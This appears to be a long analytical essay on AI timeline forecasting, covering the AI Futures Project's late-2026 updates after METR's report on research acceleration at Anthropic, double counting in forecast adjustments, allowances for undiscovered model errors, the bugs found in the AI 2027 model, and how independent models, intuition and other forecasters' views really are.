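The group's current forecasts date from 10 November 2026 and predict much earlier dates than its August ones. All the forecasters now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to his statement in Mowshowitz's account of the update, and Kokotajlo's August forecast had given a 50% chance before 2029. The change for TED-AI was also large. Kokotajlo had earlier lowered his probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, while the lowest of the November figures is 35%.

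They moved mainly because of a METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived their speed-up factor of 1.7 from these estimates. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November.

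An unadjusted August model was therefore no longer a sensible starting point. The group used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping rollouts with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
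| Extrapolating how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| A small model by the researcher Tom Davidson | during 2027 |
| Extrapolating staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid 2028 |

When a forecaster uses several models, the size and direction of the gap depend on which model is compared with the final timeline. A final median in 2027 is at most ten months later than the full model's date of February 2027, but earlier than the mid-2028 result from staff estimates. One of the simpler methods, extrapolating the automation of Anthropic's research, ignores the further speed-up that automation brings, so its date is probably too late. Extrapolating staff's estimates has the same omission, but staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the date too early.

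The full model's date is five to seven months earlier than the one from research taste, partly because the model includes the further speed-up from automation and partly because the rollouts it keeps usually start with better research taste. The difference therefore overstates the effect of automation alone.

Outsiders can't check much of the new evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data was proprietary and could help competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

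METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A forecaster would need that analysis to decide whether to move the date later for a shortage of computing power or data. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts without being able to establish which missing factor or mistaken parameter had made their model wrong.

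### When the trend already includes the factor

A factor can be missing from a model's equations and still affect its output, because the trend the model extrapolates may already reflect it. In that case, adjusting for the factor counts it twice.

An adjustment for a factor should include only the difference between its future effect and its average effect over the period used to fit the trend. Suppose an AI's capability has been doubling three times a year, and AI's help with the research contributed half a doubling of that. At that rate, a milestone 12 doublings away would take four years to reach. If the forecaster now expects AI's help to contribute one doubling a year, the new growth rate should be 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 doublings a year, which gives about 3.4 years. Mistakenly adding the whole new contribution to the old trend would give four doublings a year and a wait of only three years.

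The AI Futures Project found an error of this kind in its own model. Until August 2026, the model treated the current rate of progress as the rate humans would achieve without AI. It therefore underestimated the growth in effective compute behind recent trends and overestimated how productive each unit of effective compute was. When the simulation added AI's contribution to future growth, it predicted AC too early. The group corrected the error once it judged that AI was noticeably speeding up research.

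Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 models already halved the growth of computing power from 2029 and slowed the growth of the research workforce from about 2028. A forecaster who moved the date later because spending can't keep rising so fast would be counting that slowdown twice. Adjusting for a severe recession in 2027 would be legitimate, because neither the models nor the past trend included one.

The messiness of real work is harder to adjust for. In November 2026 Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AIs can do in practice, because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. How much later this should move a forecast that uses time horizon depends on how much the forecast already allows for it. Lifland's simpler 2025 model did allow for it. He started with a threshold of six months on real programming work and raised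 it to ten years, partly because METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback. Ten working years is 20 times as long as six working months, or 4.3 more doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, the higher threshold adds about 19 months to the forecast before any acceleration. Naam's objection applies much more strongly to Jurkovic's version, which has a threshold of only a month and a half.

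Naam also made a stronger claim, which Lifland's allowance does not cover. Using data from inside OpenAI, he argued that the length of real tasks AIs could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. A higher threshold corrects for a constant difference between benchmarks and real work, but if the difference is growing, the forecaster also needs a slower growth rate. Naam's evidence covers only a few months at one company, and it conflicts with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up. His argument is stronger against extrapolating time horizon than against extrapolating coding uplift, which is supposed to measure how much AI helps with real work.

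Ryan Greenblatt avoided the problem by treating the benchmark and the milestone as separate steps. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he thought it unlikely that AIs would be 80% reliable on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. Even if they were, he thought, full automation of AI research would probably not follow in time. Separating the steps makes double counting easier to spot, because an allowance for messy work belongs only in the second.

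Halstead raised the same question about his own adjustment. If AIs' poor judgment or misaligned behaviour makes them less useful to programmers, measurements of coding uplift already reflect this, so extrapolations from them should need no correction. But he thought a correction might still be needed if companies require both technical ability and trustworthiness, and trustworthiness improves more slowly.

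For example, suppose an AI's usefulness equals its technical ability or its trustworthiness, whichever is lower. Technical ability starts at 1 and doubles every four months, while trustworthiness starts at 4 and doubles every eight. For the first 16 months, usefulness doubles every four months, and a forecaster can't see the coming slowdown in the trend. Then trustworthiness becomes the limit, and usefulness doubles only every eight months. Extrapolating the early trend predicts a usefulness of 64 at 24 months, but usefulness doesn't reach 64 until 32 months. If trustworthiness had been the limit from the start, the measured trend would already reflect the slower pace and would need no adjustment.

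The same test applies to Lifland's two named factors. His case for hardware automation is stronger, because AIs have never run chip factories or built data centres on a large scale, so past trends can't include the effect. The case for adjusting for a data shortage is less clear. Companies produced the past trend while working around whatever shortages they had, so a data shortage justifies a later date only if data becomes harder to obtain relative to everything else. Lifland's uncertainty about the direction suggests that this adjustment should be small.

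Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. Mowshowitz made only minor changes after METR's report because he had already taken seriously what staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their pace of progress. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast slightly earlier because of private information, and in April the whole group had given some weight to company researchers' predictions. To the extent that company staff were describing the acceleration METR later measured, the report should have moved the group's forecasts less than those of someone learning of the acceleration for the first time.

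## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

In December 2025, Lifland moved his dates later, mainly because the model might contain mistakes nobody had found yet. A forecaster can estimate how long a shortage of training data would last, but can't directly estimate the effect of an undiscovered mistake. They can only ask how often models like theirs fail, and what they would believe if this one had.

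### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The usual way to think about this comes from research on catastrophes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagined a scientific report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the disaster if the report's argument is sound, and the argument might not be. If X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

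P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X|A), and the reader has to guess the rest. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

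Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Scott Alexander, a blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, discussed the same case. A popular argument for the collider's safety was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. Based on this argument, one online commenter put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10²⁵.

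Giddings and Mangano, the physicists officially responsible for investigating the risk, noticed a flaw in the argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might be moving fast enough to fly harmlessly through the Earth, while one made in the collider might not. They then used a more complicated argument, involving white dwarf stars, to show that the collider was safe. The commenter had reached the right conclusion but was absurdly overconfident. Alexander pointed out that if an argument is only 99% likely to be sound, it can reduce the probability of a disaster by a factor of about 100, not 10²⁰.

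Alexander distinguished the confidence inside an argument, which is the number it produces, from the confidence outside it, which also allows for the argument being wrong. In his example, an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Programmers write bugs and website staff mix up candidates far more often than once in a billion times, so someone who knows only the model's output should be much less sure that the incumbent will win. A model-based timeline likewise gives the confidence inside an argument, so a forecaster's all-things-considered timeline should also allow for the model being wrong.

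### Where the flaw might be

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds, according to whether they affect the theory, the model or the calculations. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model of the particular bodies involved, and correct arithmetic. The theory and the model need only be adequate, which means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's laws are adequate for many purposes but not for calculating the orbits of electrons. Assuming that arithmetic slips are unrelated to the other flaws,

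P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

In a timeline forecast, the theory might be that researchers can date the automation of coding by extrapolating time horizon, though the AI Futures Project itself doubts whether any finite time horizon corresponds to AC. The model is the choice of which influences to put in the equations, and the calculations are the code. A forecaster who gives the theory, model and calculations a 90%, 90% and 97% chance of being good enough should have about 79% confidence that all three are.

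Nobody has measured how often timeline models fail, but Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1 to 2% of the times they administer a drug. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying errors. Audits found errors in about 88% of the spreadsheets organisations were using. Many of these errors would not change a conclusion, but they make it hard to believe that a simulation with 33 parameters has no mistakes.

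The formula matters most when the argument gives an extreme probability. If a timeline model gives a 70% chance of AC by some date and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, allowing for the flaw changes the 70% by at most 0.07 percentage points. The correction is large enough to matter only because a sensible forecaster might give a timeline model a 20% or even 50% chance of failing.

### Halstead's adjustment

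In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model, with Halstead's parameters, gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%.

The formula reproduces his numbers if he trusts the model 80% and has a fallback view, meaning what he would believe if the model were worthless, of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

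by 2030: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

by 2035: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

This is only an illustration. Halstead did not say he calculated his forecast this way, and he was also allowing for factors he could name. His numbers fit 50% trust in the model equally well, with a fallback view of 50% by 2030 and 70% by 2035, so a reader can't work out how much he trusts the model from the size of his adjustment. But under this method his trust would have to be below 86%, because at that level the model alone would contribute slightly more than 60% by 2030, which exceeds his figure even with a fallback view of zero.

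Some forecasters hold views like the 20% and 40% fallback. Ord (2026), in *broad timelines*, gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This definition is more demanding than AC, so his dates for AC would presumably be earlier.

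Most mistakes leave a model partly right, so splitting the possibilities into "sound" and "worthless" is crude. A bug that shifts the output by nine months makes the model unreliable on whether AC arrives in 2027 or 2028, but hardly affects its estimate of whether AC arrives this decade or next. If the likely flaws are of this sort, P(X|not A) should be close to the model's own figure and the adjustment should be small. A very different fallback view makes sense only for the chance that the theory is wrong, for example because time horizon has little to do with replacing programmers.

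### Why unknown errors might mean later dates

The formula doesn't imply that allowing for mistakes should delay a forecast. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true probability is lower than the estimate. They accepted that this objection would succeed in many cases, but not in theirs, because almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher. If the estimate is 70%, the true probability could be well above or well below it.

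Alexander's answer covers more cases. Weak evidence should move people less from what they believed before they had it. Someone who finds out that the election model is worthless should go back to thinking the race is about even, as they did before they saw the model. But someone who calculates that Bob has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion players should not raise that figure to allow for the chance that they have misunderstood the lottery. If it is rigged, it is no more likely to be rigged for Bob than for anyone else.

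Allowing for model error therefore moves a timeline toward the fallback view, which may be later or earlier than the model's. When a forecaster mixes two distributions, the median of the mixture always lies between the two original medians. At the earlier median, one distribution has reached 50% and the other has reached at most 50%, so their weighted average is at most 50%. By the same reasoning, it is at least 50% at the later median.

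Suppose a forecaster's fallback view gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2038 and 66% by the end of 2055. The forecaster puts 80% of the weight on a model and the rest on the fallback view. This table shows the resulting forecasts for two invented models of the same milestone.

| Model's median | Median after mixing | Calculation at the new median |
|---|---|---|
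| End of 2028 | End of 2030 | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% |
| End of 2060 | End of 2055 | 0.8 × 46% + 0.2 × 66% = 50% |

Allowing for the same chance that the model is wrong makes the near forecast two years later and the distant one five years earlier. A forecaster whose model gives a date in the next few years will usually shift to a later one, because most of the views they might fall back on give later dates.

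The late end of the distribution can move much further than the median. Half of this fallback view's probability lies after 2038, and the view has 20% of the weight, so at least 10% of the mixture's probability lies after that date, even if the model gave a 100% chance that the milestone would arrive by 2030. This is one way an adjustment like Lifland's in December 2025 can move the median by a year and a half and the 90% date by 23 years.

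Another reason to expect delays is that people who list the steps in a project tend to leave some out, and the missing steps rarely make the project shorter. A commenter on *broad timelines* gives the example of a project whose listed steps add up to four months, but which they expect to take six.

Lifland and Jurkovic tried to include this effect in the more complex of their 2025 models. The last of its seven gaps in AI ability was a catch-all for "unknown unknowns". Lifland's median for this gap was 5.5 months, Jurkovic's was 3 and FutureSearch's was 14.7. A forecaster who moved that model's forecast later because AIs might face unforeseen difficulties would count some of those difficulties twice. But the catch-all did not cover mistakes in the model itself, so it was still reasonable to allow for those separately.

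Lifland based his case partly on experience. By the end of 2025, he thought the 2030 date he had given in April for the superhuman coder looked more accurate than the earlier dates from his models, and he was glad he had allowed for unknown unknowns. He wanted a smaller allowance for mistakes in the new model because the group had tested it much more thoroughly.

### The mistakes in the AI 2027 model

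The 2025 models contained mistakes, and fixing those mistakes made the forecasts later. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal uncovered a bug in the code in a long critique of the models.

The models assumed that AI would speed up AI research more and more on the way to the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic illustrate the bug with a speed-up factor that starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5. A factor of 1 means no speed-up, so they intended the amount above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through the required progress, the factor should have been

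1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 ÷ 0.1) = 1.87.

The code made the whole factor grow exponentially instead, which gave

1.1 × √(8.5 ÷ 1.1) = 3.06.

A bug made simulated research at the halfway point go over 60% faster than the forecasters intended. This made the median about nine months too early.

The model handled diminishing returns wrongly, and the code implemented the model as written. The equations implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever. The forecasters had not realised they were assuming this. Suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson, led Lifland to correct this in May 2025, but nobody noticed the interpolation bug until titotal's critique the following month.

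*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which the AI Futures Project published in late 2025, reports the combined effect of fixing everything that titotal and Johnson had pointed out, plus a few small problems the group had found itself. The simpler model's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group had offered to pay people who found mistakes, and it gave the two critics $500 each.

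The December 2025 model made Lifland's date for the superhuman coder roughly five years later. At most about three of those years came from correcting problems with the old equations or code. Diminishing returns, the bug and a more cautious method of interpolation account for two of the three, and the computing power needed for experiments, which the old model left out, accounts for the other. The remaining two years came from new estimates, including over half a year because the time horizon at 80% reliability had grown more slowly than Lifland expected. In April, his final date had been almost three years later than the simpler model's median. His allowance for factors outside the model was therefore about as large as the effect of the flaws found later, at least if the December model was right about the size of that effect.

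### Errors in the other direction

Mistakes can also make a forecast too late. The AI Futures Project borrowed many ideas from the Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model by Tom Davidson. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that Davidson's estimates of some important parameters were far off, and that correcting them moves the median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. That change is larger than the combined effect of all the fixes to the simpler 2025 model.

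The two corrections fit the rule about mixtures. The near forecast moved later and the distant one earlier. A forecaster in 2025 with a fallback median in the early 2030s would have adjusted both models in the right direction. These are only two cases, though, and the people judging which parameters were wrong already expected powerful AI in roughly that period.

The forecasters concluded from METR's report in November 2026 that their model was wrong in the opposite direction from its predecessor. The allowance Lifland made in August for unknown mistakes had therefore moved him further from the view he would soon adopt.

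People are also more likely to find some mistakes than others. A scenario set in 2027 attracts critics who think 2027 is too early, and they tend to look for the mistakes that made it early. A bug that made the model's forecast nine months too late might have gone unnoticed for longer. The known mistakes in the AI 2027 model are therefore weaker evidence about mistakes in general than they appear.

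A second selection effect favours Lifland's side of the argument. If ten groups build timeline models, the one with the earliest date is more likely than the others to contain mistakes that make it early. Early dates also get more attention. Someone who hears about a model because its forecast is startling has more reason to expect a mistake in that direction than someone who picked a model before seeing its output. By the same reasoning, an unusually late date probably needs correcting towards an earlier one.

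### Making the allowance specific

An allowance for unknown mistakes is hard to argue with because it commits the forecaster to so little. If a forecaster adds a year for unknown unknowns, events in the next few months are unlikely to show that adding three months would have been better. They might also be adding the year because the model's answer makes them uncomfortable, and neither they nor their readers could easily tell.

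titotal objected that the 2025 models severely underestimated uncertainty despite their wide intervals. The AI Futures Project agreed to some extent, and replied that its forecasters also had uncertainty outside the model. titotal did not propose another model and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland broadly agreed with this advice but thought it was hard to apply without numbers. Spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years is one kind of extreme uncertainty, and it gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving in the next ten years. Giving even a little weight to the views of people who run AI companies, many of whom expect AGI soon, leads to a much higher figure and different plans. Rejecting a model still leaves the forecaster needing a fallback view, and that view needs numbers too.

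Halstead's August 2026 takeoff forecast makes a more specific allowance for unknown problems. He thought real AI research might have bottlenecks that a simple mathematical model would miss, such as steps researchers have to do one after another. He expected these to matter mostly when the model predicted a very fast takeoff, so he gave each rollout a 25% chance of a minimum takeoff length of six months from AC to TED-AI. In a rollout with this minimum, he would change a prediction of two months to six months but leave a prediction of two years alone.

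He had some reason to expect missing steps of this kind. Until that month, the model had left out the time companies need to retrain their AIs with newly discovered algorithms, and adding it made takeoff somewhat slower. Halstead's 25% and six months are still guesses, but anyone who disagrees can change them and rerun the simulation, which they couldn't do if the adjustment were only a later date.

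Readers also need to know whether a published number already includes the allowance. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has contrasted two norms for reporting a forecast, one that includes a discount for unknown flaws and one that leaves it out. Including the discount brings the number closer to what someone should use to make a decision, while leaving it out lets readers see more clearly what the argument itself implies and apply their own discount.

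Readers can discount a forecast too much if they mistake an adjusted figure for the model's raw output. Suppose a forecaster's model gives 70%, but they report 60% because they give the model 80% weight and put the other 20% on a fallback estimate of 20%. A reader with the same doubts takes the 60% for the raw output and makes the same adjustment again, which gives 52%. A third person adjusts the reader's figure in the same way and gets 46%. The forecast has fallen 24 percentage points from the model's output, though nobody has found a new flaw. Publishing the 70% and the 60% side by side, with labels, prevents this.

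## How far model, intuition and other people's views are independent

A forecaster's intuition can shape their model, because the same person chooses the equations and parameters and then judges whether the output is believable. Agreement between the two is evidence that both are right only if they could easily have disagreed.

Suppose it is January 2027, a milestone is 12 doublings of time horizon away, and forecasters think the evidence supports any doubling time from four to seven months. A doubling time of four months puts the milestone in January 2031, and seven months puts it in January 2034. A forecaster who already expects 2031 will probably find four months the more natural reading of the data, while one who expects 2034 will probably prefer seven. Each forecaster's model will then match their all-things-considered timeline, but neither will have learned anything about the date,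 because they chose the doubling time that fit what they already expected.

Checking for errors can have the same effect. If the model gives a surprising date, the forecaster rechecks the parameters and code until the date looks reasonable. They have less reason to check if it gives the date they expected. So they are more likely to miss mistakes that push the output towards their belief than mistakes that push it away.

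A large gap is also hard to interpret because it is often a conflict between one person's own judgments. Their opinions about doubling times and thresholds imply one date, but they expect another. Unless the model leaves something out, at least one of these opinions is wrong, but the size of the gap doesn't show which. Forecasters who choose parameters without thinking about the resulting date will also tend to have larger gaps than those who adjust parameters to get the date they expect, so the more honest method can make a model look less trustworthy.

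### Whether judgment belongs in the parameters

In the June 2025 critique that uncovered the interpolation bug, titotal mostly objected to how much the AI 2027 timeline models relied on judgment. As a physicist, titotal wanted a model to have strong conceptual support, or to have passed tests against existing data, before anyone based life decisions on it.

One dispute was about RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. The more complex of the two models starts from the date when AIs "saturate" this benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human would average, at a time when the best AI scored about 0.6. They fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the record scores so far, but the simulation used an interval supplied by each forecaster instead of the curve's result.

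| Source | 80% interval for saturation |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve, as titotal read it | early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland and FutureSearch | September 2025 to January 2031 |

The write-up's one reason for departing from the curve was that nobody had reported a new record in the first quarter of 2025, so the curve was probably a little too fast. That supports a later date, which fits Lifland's interval but not Jurkovic's, which starts and ends earlier than the curve's. Lifland also thought the curve understated the uncertainty, and he had a good case, because its interval covered only uncertainty about the highest achievable score.

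titotal thought the write-up misled readers by implying that the curve fed into the simulation. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project accepted that the text had been unclear and reworded it. It still defended the practice, arguing that a forecaster who has reason to think an extrapolation is wrong should adjust it.

The curve depended on judgment too. When titotal fitted it without assuming a maximum score, it levelled off near the scores AIs had already reached. Lifland thought it made no sense to give that fit weight, because METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0. He and Jurkovic had assumed a maximum of about 2.0, although the midpoints of METR's estimates averaged 1.67. A logistic curve flattens as it nears its maximum, so the assumed maximum matters. A score of 1.5 is 75% of the way to 2.0 but 90% of the way to 1.67. If the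 maximum were 1.4, titotal pointed out, AIs would never saturate the benchmark. The fit that used the least judgment was also the least believable, which supports Lifland on the principle, though titotal was right about the presentation.

The assumption that doublings of time horizon get faster had a larger effect on the simpler model. titotal complained that nobody had explained why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last, or put any uncertainty around the figure. On this "superexponential" curve, the starting horizon doesn't affect the date when the horizon becomes infinite. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The group replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first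 doubling time, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AIs already are.

titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. The group liked this demonstration and agreed that the data alone could not settle the matter. It relied on two conceptual arguments instead:

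- An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and steady exponential growth never gets there.
- Long tasks depend heavily on planning and on noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another better than specialised knowledge carries over between short ones, so later doublings should be easier.

After developing these arguments, the forecasters thought they should have given acceleration a higher probability than Lifland's original 45%. The first argument is hard to fault if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins. Growth could stay nearly exponential until shortly before the end, which the group considered conceivable but unlikely.

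The group's best defence was that if a forecaster left a factor out of the model, they would still adjust for it by intuition afterwards, where readers can't inspect the judgment. When Lifland switched acceleration off in his updated model, it still gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The defence is a good argument for putting judgment into the parameters, but doing so makes the gap harder to interpret, because agreement between a model and a forecaster means less when the model contains more of the forecaster's opinion.

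One reader of the exchange took the objection further, arguing that if a curve is very sensitive to its parameters and the forecaster picks the ones that feel right, they might as well draw the curve by hand. The reader gave real weight to thoughtful people having these intuitions, but little to the technical analysis. Lifland answered that he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

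titotal examined about 300 lines of code in great detail but declined to discuss the row of the results table that held the forecasters' actual beliefs. titotal's complaint was that the write-up named a couple of outside influences and explained nothing more. The group later explained that Lifland's median was later than his models' mostly because he expected the factors they left out to cause more delay than speed-up. It added that he had been right so far. This explains the direction, but the group did not list the factors or say how much each was worth. A reader still can't tell how much of Lifland's 2030 came from separate evidence and how much from a feeling that 2027 and 2028 were too early.

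### How the model and the scenario shaped each other

Oliver Habryka, whom *AI 2027* credits with helping to build its website, saw the published timelines model as one person's sanity check on a worldview the team already held. Many readers assumed that the model had produced the scenario, which he thought was nearly backwards. In his view, people who forecast something this complicated use a mental model, which has to be consistent with far more than any set of equations could represent.

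Kokotajlo replied that this description was somewhat accurate but undersold the models. He and Lifland then tried to reconstruct what had influenced what. The scenario's first date, 2027, was Kokotajlo's own median for AGI when the work began in early 2024. He had based it on arguments about training AIs to carry out long tasks and on a very crude version of the later, more complex timeline model. Later modelling and some new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because moving it would have taken a lot of work without changing its implications. Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

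The forecast of computing power was among the team's earliest work, and the scenario used its numbers directly. To choose the fictional AIs' goals, the team listed hypotheses and used the one it thought most likely. The takeoff forecast affected the order and spacing of the milestones, but Kokotajlo and Lifland could not remember whether it had changed the overall speed.

Lifland gave a similar account in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 50). He said the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. Moving the story to 2028, or making the takeoff half as fast, would have meant rewriting much of it, whereas the team could adjust the computing figures without changing much else. So a model's influence on the scenario depended partly on how much rewriting its results would have required.

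Because of this history, the agreement between Lifland and Jurkovic's models and the scenario is weaker evidence than it appears. They pointed out that every version of their models had 2027, the scenario's year, as one of the most likely years for the superhuman coder. But an early version of one model had helped to set the scenario's date, and members of the same team built the later version. The later version's results could still have differed from the scenario, and they did slightly, helping to move Kokotajlo's median by a year.

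Modelling moved Lifland further, shifting his median for AGI by four years to 2035. The shift came partly from corrections to the old models and then from the AI Futures Project's new one. If the models had only reflected his intuition, they would not have changed his mind this much.

These changes also mean that Lifland's later beliefs were not independent of his models. When a forecaster has worked with a model for a year, a small gap between its timeline and their own may mean that they fitted the parameters to their belief or that their belief has followed the output. Either way, the two timelines are not separate opinions. A forecaster who wants to compare independent estimates has to write down a date before building the model, as Kokotajlo did, more or less by accident, when he set a story in 2027.

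### Three methods and one forecaster

Kokotajlo took some confidence in August 2026 from the agreement between his forecasts based on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. He said they had given basically the same answer "independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied, and the group calculated the dates afterwards.

The evidence comes from different places. METR times people on tasks, Anthropic surveys its staff, and revenue comes from customers' payments. An error in METR's timings would not affect a company's revenue. But Kokotajlo decided how long a horizon, how high an uplift and how much revenue would correspond to AC. Someone impressed by current AIs will tend to set all three thresholds low, which moves all three dates earlier.

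His April cut to the horizon required for AC, from three years to one, was a change of this kind. With a four-month doubling time, it brings AC about six months closer, not counting any acceleration. In his simple extrapolation of uplift, he used a threshold of 20x, while the full model implied 32x. He chose the lower figure because the model doesn't account for the possibility that AIs complete coding tasks less efficiently than humans. With 32x and his five-month doubling time, the extrapolation would have given a date three and a half months later.

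The three methods also share most of the model. Each one sets only how much effective compute AC requires, and the model converts that requirement into a date using the same forecasts of computing power, research staff and AI-assisted research. If effective compute grows more slowly after 2027 than these forecasts imply, all three dates will be too early, but they may still agree just as closely.

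Kokotajlo saw further convergence when he compared real events with the *AI 2027* scenario. But the scenario's date came largely from his own 2024 median, so this method rescales an old opinion of his by the measured pace of progress. The measurement does add information, since progress could have been far slower than in the scenario. It also leaves room for choice, since Kokotajlo's 75% came from a range of roughly 70 to 90%, depending on which metrics the group included and how it combined them.

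The group tried not to look at results while choosing parameters. The one exception was Lifland, who looked at the simplified uplift model's results before setting his own uplift parameters. Not looking also offers less protection when the result is easy to work out, such as by multiplying about four doublings by five months. Kokotajlo said he didn't do this calculation in his head, but readers have to take his word for it.

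Lifland had tried a stricter procedure in 2025, described in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. He needed a number for how much easier each doubling of time horizon is than the last. He estimated, without knowing what number his answers implied, how hard it would be for AIs to get from one-hour to four-hour tasks, from one week to four weeks, and from one year to four years. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling is 0.93 times as hard as the one before, while comparing weeks with years implied 0.7.

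The difference between 0.93 and 0.7 is large. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and difficulty translates directly into time, all later doublings, however many, finish within 64 months at 0.93 but within 15 months at 0.7. Lifland settled on 0.92, which gives 56 months. He rejected 0.7 because it fitted past data poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with extrapolations of other trends. This was sensible, but it means he partly relied on other trends to set a parameter of the time-horizon method. If the method's results later agree with those trends, the agreement is less surprising than it looks. Lifland published his blind estimates as well as his final choice, so readers can see this influence and allow for it.

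Bringing in other forecasters adds only some independence. *AI 2027* credits FutureSearch with "independent forecasting", and FutureSearch's forecasters chose their own lengths for the gaps in AI ability. But they used the model structure that Lifland and Jurkovic had designed, and the same interval as Lifland for RE-Bench. Their participation tested the parameters, but a mistake in the shared equations or code could have affected everyone's results.

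According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved towards FutureSearch's later median during 2025, and then Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back in early 2026. Part of Lifland's shift towards it came from correcting the model that FutureSearch had also used, so the drift was weaker evidence of separate forecasters converging on the truth than it could have seemed in January 2026. Applying the same corrections to FutureSearch's original forecast would presumably have made it later too, keeping it further from Lifland's.

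### Counting one opinion several times

Other forecasters' views create a similar problem. Kokotajlo's doubling time for uplift was already partly based on Lifland's and Greenblatt's views. For current uplift, he also drew on Greenblatt's private estimate that AI was speeding up research labour by a factor of 1.7. A reader who averages all three forecasts counts Lifland's and Greenblatt's views once directly and again through Kokotajlo's.

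Suppose Ana thinks a milestone will arrive in 2028. Ben and Chloe each think 2034, but both respect Ana, so each publishes 2031, the midpoint between her date and their own.

| | Independent impression | Published date |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2028 |
| Ben | 2034 | 2031 |
| Chloe | 2034 | 2031 |
| Average | 2032 | 2030 |

Averaging the three published dates gives 2030, but weighting the forecasters' own impressions equally would give 2032. The published average is earlier because Ana's impression makes up all of her date and half of each of the others, which gives her two thirds of the weight and Ben and Chloe a sixth each. The published dates span only three years, while the impressions span six, so a reader will think the forecasters agree more than they do. If Ben later sees that Chloe has also published 2031 and becomes more confident, he is partly counting Ana's impression a second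 time.

Polling firms cause a similar problem, known as herding, when they adjust their results towards those of other firms. Each poll may look more reasonable, but the polling average becomes less accurate.

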